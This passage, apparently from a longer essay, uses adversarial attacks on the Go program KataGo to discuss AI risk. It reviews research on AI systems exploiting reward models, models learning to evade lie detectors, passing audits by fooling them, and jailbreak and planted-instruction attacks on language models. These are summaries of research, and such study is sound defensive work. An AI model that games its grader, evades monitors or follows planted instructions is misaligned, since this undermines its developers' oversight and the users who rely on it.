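Researchers had expected a program's worst-case strength to be closer to its average strength in Go than in other domains, because every opponent in Go is trying to win and a program faces hostile play from its first training game. Tseng and colleagues add that an attacker can only choose among legal moves, and that nothing in Go forces a trade-off between playing well in general and resisting attacks. In image recognition, by contrast, a network may have to give up some accuracy on normal images to resist altered ones. Their ninth victim did lose about 107 rating points at ordinary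 Go, but that may reflect the training method rather than the game.

It is harder to say whether KataGo's worst case is also worse than a human's. Tseng and colleagues argue convincingly that amateurs would avoid these blunders, but people may have blind spots of their own that nobody has searched for in the same way. An attacker can't read a professional's move probabilities or play a million games against her, and she would probably change her play after the first few strange defeats.

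## What do the attacks imply for arguments about AI risk?

One worry about advanced AI is that strong optimisation finds whatever its designers overlooked. If a system can satisfy its objective without doing what they wanted, enough training or search will probably lead it there, and a failure that was merely conceivable becomes likely. Go programs look like a counterexample. The argument from them has four steps:

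1. Go programs are powerful optimisers.
2. Their training optimised them hard for an exact objective, winning under fixed rules.
3. No disaster of specification followed. The programs didn't learn to "win" in some way that their designers would reject, but became extremely good at Go.
4. Strong optimisation therefore need not turn conceivable failures into likely ones.

The cyclic attack doesn't contradict the claim that no specification disaster followed, because KataGo does badly on its own training objective when it loses a ring of stones. The pass attack comes closer to contradicting it, since that attack depends on the difference between the literal scoring rules and the way people score a game. But KataGo lost under the literal rules, so it hadn't found a loophole in them.

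The adversaries are a better counterexample. They are also Go programs rewarded for winning, but the gift-adversary learned to drag games out to the move limit. The researchers noticed and changed the reward, so this was not a disaster, but the original reward was still misspecified.

The attacks also qualify the claim that Go programs are powerful optimisers, since KataGo is one in most positions but not in those where a group of stones forms a ring. Its objective was exact, but training optimised it to beat opponents like itself, which turned out to be quite different from beating all opponents.

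The conclusion is only that strong optimisation "need not" make failures likely, so a single example is enough to support it, and KataGo's training is still one. But in the attacks, optimisation did make a conceivable failure likely, although it was the opponent's optimisation and not KataGo's. Large rings of stones in danger of capture are very rare in normal games, but the cyclic-adversary, which was optimised to beat KataGo, created them routinely. The record of Go programs therefore gives little reassurance about systems that somebody else is trying to exploit.

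### Hidden failures or harmless ones?

On a pessimistic reading, the attacks show that high average skill can hide a serious failure for years, since ordinary use hadn't revealed how easily KataGo could be beaten.

More ordinary testing wouldn't necessarily have helped. If a program fails in one of every 10,000 ordinary games, a developer who tests it in 1,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures. But an opponent who knows how to cause the failure can do so in almost every game.

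The attacks can also be read as less alarming, because the failures appeared only under a dedicated search that took a lot of computation. When KataGo failed, it just lost, whereas many arguments about dangerous AI concern systems that skilfully pursue an aim other than the intended one.

Adam Gleave, a co-author of both the robot study and the Go studies, discusses this objection in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay for FAR AI. He agrees that most such failures look like incompetence, and that incompetent systems are unlikely to endanger humanity by themselves. But he worries that a capable AI with bad aims could exploit other systems that people rely on to train it, check it or keep it under control.

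The essay also considers whether these flaws show that current AI only imitates intelligence. If so, AI capable of transforming society might be decades away, and it might be robust by the time it arrives. Gleave finds this plausible but very uncertain. People may have similar flaws that are harder to find, because experiments on people are expensive and brains are harder to inspect than neural networks. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have become far more capable since 2023 while remaining exploitable, so exploitability is a poor sign that capable AI is far off.

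KataGo's losses to the cyclic attack are hardly evidence that strong optimisation produces systems with the wrong goals, so the relaxed reading is right on that point. But it gives little reassurance about reliability, because an AI system with good goals can still do great damage through a simple mistake if it controls something important.

### Could people beat a hostile AI through its blind spots?

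If a program that plays at 17 kyu can beat KataGo, perhaps people could defeat a hostile advanced AI by finding a situation that it misjudges. Some of the evidence from Go supports this. Even with very deep search, KataGo didn't reliably detect its own mistake, so a more capable system might also miss its weaknesses. Several programs had the same weakness involving rings of stones, which suggests that people could use what they learned from one system against another. Developers could also freeze a copy of their own model and train an adversary against it in advance.

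There are stronger reasons to doubt that people could defeat a hostile AI this way. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to make the continuous attack work, and his failures had no consequences, but someone facing a hostile AI might get only one attempt. KataGo also kept making the same kind of mistake after each defeat, whereas an advanced AI might learn from a defeat and change its behaviour. It could even use the researchers' methods to look for its own weaknesses first.

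Causing an AI to make a mistake doesn't necessarily stop it. Losing a large ring of stones is fatal in Go because the game ends and the score is final. Outside a game, a hostile system could recover from a mistake, or the mistake could harm the people who caused it.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* considers the possibility that even far more capable systems never become robust, which it treats as the hardest case for safety. AI systems with good aims would then be exploitable too, and might be unable to restrain hostile ones. People can also be manipulated, and Gleave mentions cult members who have lost their possessions, freedom and sometimes their lives.

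One possible result is a standoff in which nobody attacks for fear of retaliation. Gleave considers this unstable, because it is often hard to tell who is behind a cyberattack and many actors can launch one. AI systems might instead agree not to exploit each other, perhaps by modifying themselves so that they couldn't, but such modifications would be difficult to verify.

The methods used against KataGo seem more useful for testing a system before release than for fighting one that has already turned hostile.

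### Could a system exploit its own grader?

Gleave is mainly concerned about AI systems that help train or check other AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people compare a language model's answers, and developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

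If a reward model overrates some kinds of answer, training a language model to score well on it will tend to find them. This can happen without the language model intending to deceive anyone, just as the cyclic-adversary exploited rings without intending to. Gleave notes that reward models have given high scores to gibberish. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model.

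The essay rates several uses of helper systems by how easily the main system could exploit the helper and how much incentive it would have to do so. Gleave describes the ratings as subjective.

| Use of the helper | Main system's ability to exploit it | Main system's incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Medium | High | High |
| AI assistance for human supervisors | Medium | High | High |
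| Learning to imitate examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Combining copies of an imitation-trained model | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing a system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Auditing tools get a better rating because their output doesn't directly train the main system. But developers are unlikely to scrap an expensive model after one failed check. If they adjust the training and test again until it passes, they may end up selecting a model that fools the test.

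In a comment on the essay, a reader objected that RLHF doesn't need a reward model that is robust to every possible answer, only one that can judge the answers the language model currently gives. When the language model starts to exploit an error in the reward model, people see the resulting answers and correct it. Poor robustness then means only that training needs more human feedback, and larger models have tended to need less. Some newer methods also train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

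Gleave partly agreed, and wrote that an improved form of RLHF might well be enough to make things go well. But he thought the amount of feedback could become impractical if people had to correct nearly every exploit separately. Deliberate adversarial training leaves models vulnerable, and he saw no reason why the corrections in RLHF would work better.

The nine-round contest between attack and defence offers some support for both sides. KataGo's defenders could easily correct each weakness once an adversary had found it, but adversaries always found another. Correction was also easier in Go because the simulator recorded every loss, whereas people don't always notice when a system has fooled them. Gleave gives the example of a system that learned in training to appear to grasp an object without doing so, and fooled its human judges.

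He suggests changing the training to make exploitation less of a problem. Developers would train the main system on the current reward model, collect human feedback on the result and update the reward model. They would then return the main system to its earlier state and train it again. The reward model could still be fooled once, but the main system wouldn't keep what it had learned from the mistake. This would require a lot of repeated training, and people would still have to recognise the exploit.

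### Tests of graders and monitors

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested whether adversarial training makes reward models harder to exploit. They took prompts with one good answer and three worse ones, and made up to 512 rounds of small edits to each worse answer to try to raise its score above the good one's. Simple edits, such as swapping words or letters, succeeded for 93 per cent of the worse answers against an ordinary reward model and 63 per cent against one trained on several kinds of attack. With substitutions that fitted the context, adversarial training reduced the success rate only from 99 to 97 per cent, but raised the average number of edits from 49 to 83.

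They then trained two larger reward models, one ordinary and one hardened against attacks in the same way, and used them to train language models with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In one comparison, another language model acting as judge preferred the answers from the model trained with the hardened reward model in 46.5 per cent of cases and the other model's answers in 42.5 per cent, with the rest tied. The improvement was statistically significant but small, and the judge could have blind spots of its own.

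Other researchers have tested lie detectors, which flag suspicious answers so that more careful and expensive reviewers can check them. But a model may learn to lie in ways the detector misses. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that models with one, three and eight billion parameters all ended up with low rates of deception if the detector caught more than 90 per cent of lies. With less accurate detectors, the results varied.

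*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), which Gleave co-wrote, extended this method to much larger models. With a detector that caught 99 per cent of lies, undetected deception fell from 34 per cent for models with one billion parameters to 14 per cent for models with 405 billion. Training against a monitor therefore doesn't inevitably teach a model to evade it. But 14 per cent is still a lot of undetected deception, and the detector could raise an impractical number of false alarms when the training data differed from the data the detector had learned on.

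### Is Go typical?

Go is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so the whole purpose of training a Go program is to make it resist an opponent. Since even these programs could be exploited, *Beyond the Board* infers that robustness will be harder to achieve in more complicated situations outside Go.

Image recognition gives some support for this. Gleave describes a leading defence from 2022 that guaranteed 77.8 per cent accuracy on a standard set of images under extremely small changes. The guarantee fell to 54.6 per cent for changes three times as large but still invisible to people. Even this limited protection reduced accuracy on unaltered images. The defended system reached 84 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for the best system without such a defence.

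But the Go attackers also had advantages that attackers elsewhere might not have. Their opponent didn't change, so a method that worked once would probably work again. Many commercial systems also stay fixed between updates, but their developers can watch for attacks and respond. The Go attackers could also practise as much as their budget allowed. Someone who tried a million attacks on a company's system would probably attract attention, unless they could practise on a copy or a similar system.

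The zero-sum game also helped the attackers. The simulator recorded exactly who had won each game, which gave the adversary a clear signal to learn from. In other settings, it can be harder to tell whether an attack has worked, and the victim's error may not benefit the attacker much. Gleave imagines a self-driving car whose reward model mistakenly favours circling the block when certain stickers are on the road signs, but still strongly penalises crashes. The stickers would make the car late without putting anyone in danger.

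These differences matter much less when a system trains against a fixed reward model. Its opponent is frozen, it can practise throughout training, and it gets an exact score for every answer. In these respects, the Go attacks resemble a system exploiting its grader more than they resemble an outsider attacking a commercial product.

Attacking programs that play other games could show how much the vulnerability depends on Go itself. Gleave proposes attacking Leela Chess Zero, a chess program trained in the style of AlphaZero. He expects it to be harder to exploit, because in chess even search with hand-written evaluation rules can beat every human.

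### Do larger language models resist attacks better?

Language models are much more general than Go programs. Some attackers try to get them to break their developers' rules, and others hide instructions in web pages or documents that the models will read. Researchers have tested whether larger models, adversarial training and longer reasoning make these attacks less successful.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, including Gleave and Tseng, tested models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the tasks asked the model to sort texts into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, while an automated attack added a short string of text to make it choose the wrong one.

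Size alone didn't reliably protect language models from attack. When models judged whether film reviews were positive, one attack succeeded nearly every time against the smallest model and less than 20 per cent of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. But in spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one about fifty times smaller.

Adversarial training worked much better. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 attacks, successful or not, to a collection, and trained the model on a mixture of the collected attacks and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20, and further rounds brought it below 5. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness.

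As in Go, the protection didn't extend to every variation of the attack. The models had trained on attacks that put the extra text at the end. The larger models kept most of their protection when the text appeared slightly earlier, but no model reliably resisted attacks that put it at the beginning.

The study also compared the costs of attack and defence. On a logarithmic graph, the results for each model lie roughly on a straight line, which corresponds to

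A = k × D^s

Here D is the computation used for adversarial training, A is the computation an attacker needs for a 2 per cent success rate, and k and s are constants for the model. In the spam task, s was below 1 for every model size. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much computation would only double the amount the attacker needed. The attacker therefore had the advantage, but it shrank as the models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continued, which is a long extrapolation from models of this size.

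Later studies also give mixed evidence on whether larger models are more robust. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) compared 21 language models and reported that robustness generally rose with capacity, provided the model could do the task well. But it tested robustness to corrupted labels in the examples given to the model, which is quite different from robustness to an attacker searching for a weakness. A model with three billion parameters also did slightly better than one with seven billion.

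*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computation an attacker needs to succeed half the time. Going from a model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion increased that amount 20-fold for an attack that used the model's internal calculations, but only 2.8-fold for an attack that needed less computation and used ready-made rewordings. Part of the increase arises because larger models take more computation to run. This second attack still succeeded in 94 per cent of cases against the larger model within ten queries.

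More training didn't always help either. In another family of models, the same attack succeeded 50 per cent of the time after the first stage of training in following instructions, then 67 and 90 per cent after two later stages. Those stages weren't adversarial training, so this doesn't contradict the results of Howe and colleagues.

A low success rate can also reflect weak attacks. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they beat 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the 12 had shown rates near zero in their original evaluations. In a public contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 leading models to violate their policies. About one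 attempt in 29 succeeded, but participants got every model to commit every type of violation tested.

### Does longer reasoning help?

A language model can also use more computation by reasoning for longer before it answers, which resembles giving KataGo more visits. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning protected two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, from attacks without any adversarial training. Some tasks had a single correct answer, such as an arithmetic problem in which the attacker tried to make the model answer 42. In many of these, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

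The results were worse for requests for potentially harmful information. Within a few attempts, an automated attacker could usually find a version of the request that looked acceptable, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity about what the model should refuse. More reasoning can help a model apply a clear rule, but it can't resolve that ambiguity.

Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. They averaged 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the three middle levels and 22.6 at the highest. Each average is based on only 20 successful attacks, so the exact differences are uncertain. Longer reasoning made attacks harder, but some still succeeded at every level.

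*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in 12 openly available models. As one model's reasoning limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the share of planted instructions that it correctly ignored rose from about 35 to 75 per cent. Longer reasoning made little difference to how the models handled harmful requests. It also gave them more opportunities to write something unsafe or secret in the reasoning itself. When the researchers counted such text as a failure, another model's score against planted instructions fell from about 90 per cent to below 20. Such text matters mainly when attackers can read the reasoning, or when the model can act on it before giving its answer.

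An experiment in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) is closer to KataGo's difficulty with rings. Anthropic's model Claude had to classify images that an attacker had altered, but it worked from descriptions written by another model, which the alterations could fool. Giving Claude more time to reason didn't improve its results. Faulty estimates from KataGo's network limit the program's search in a similar way.
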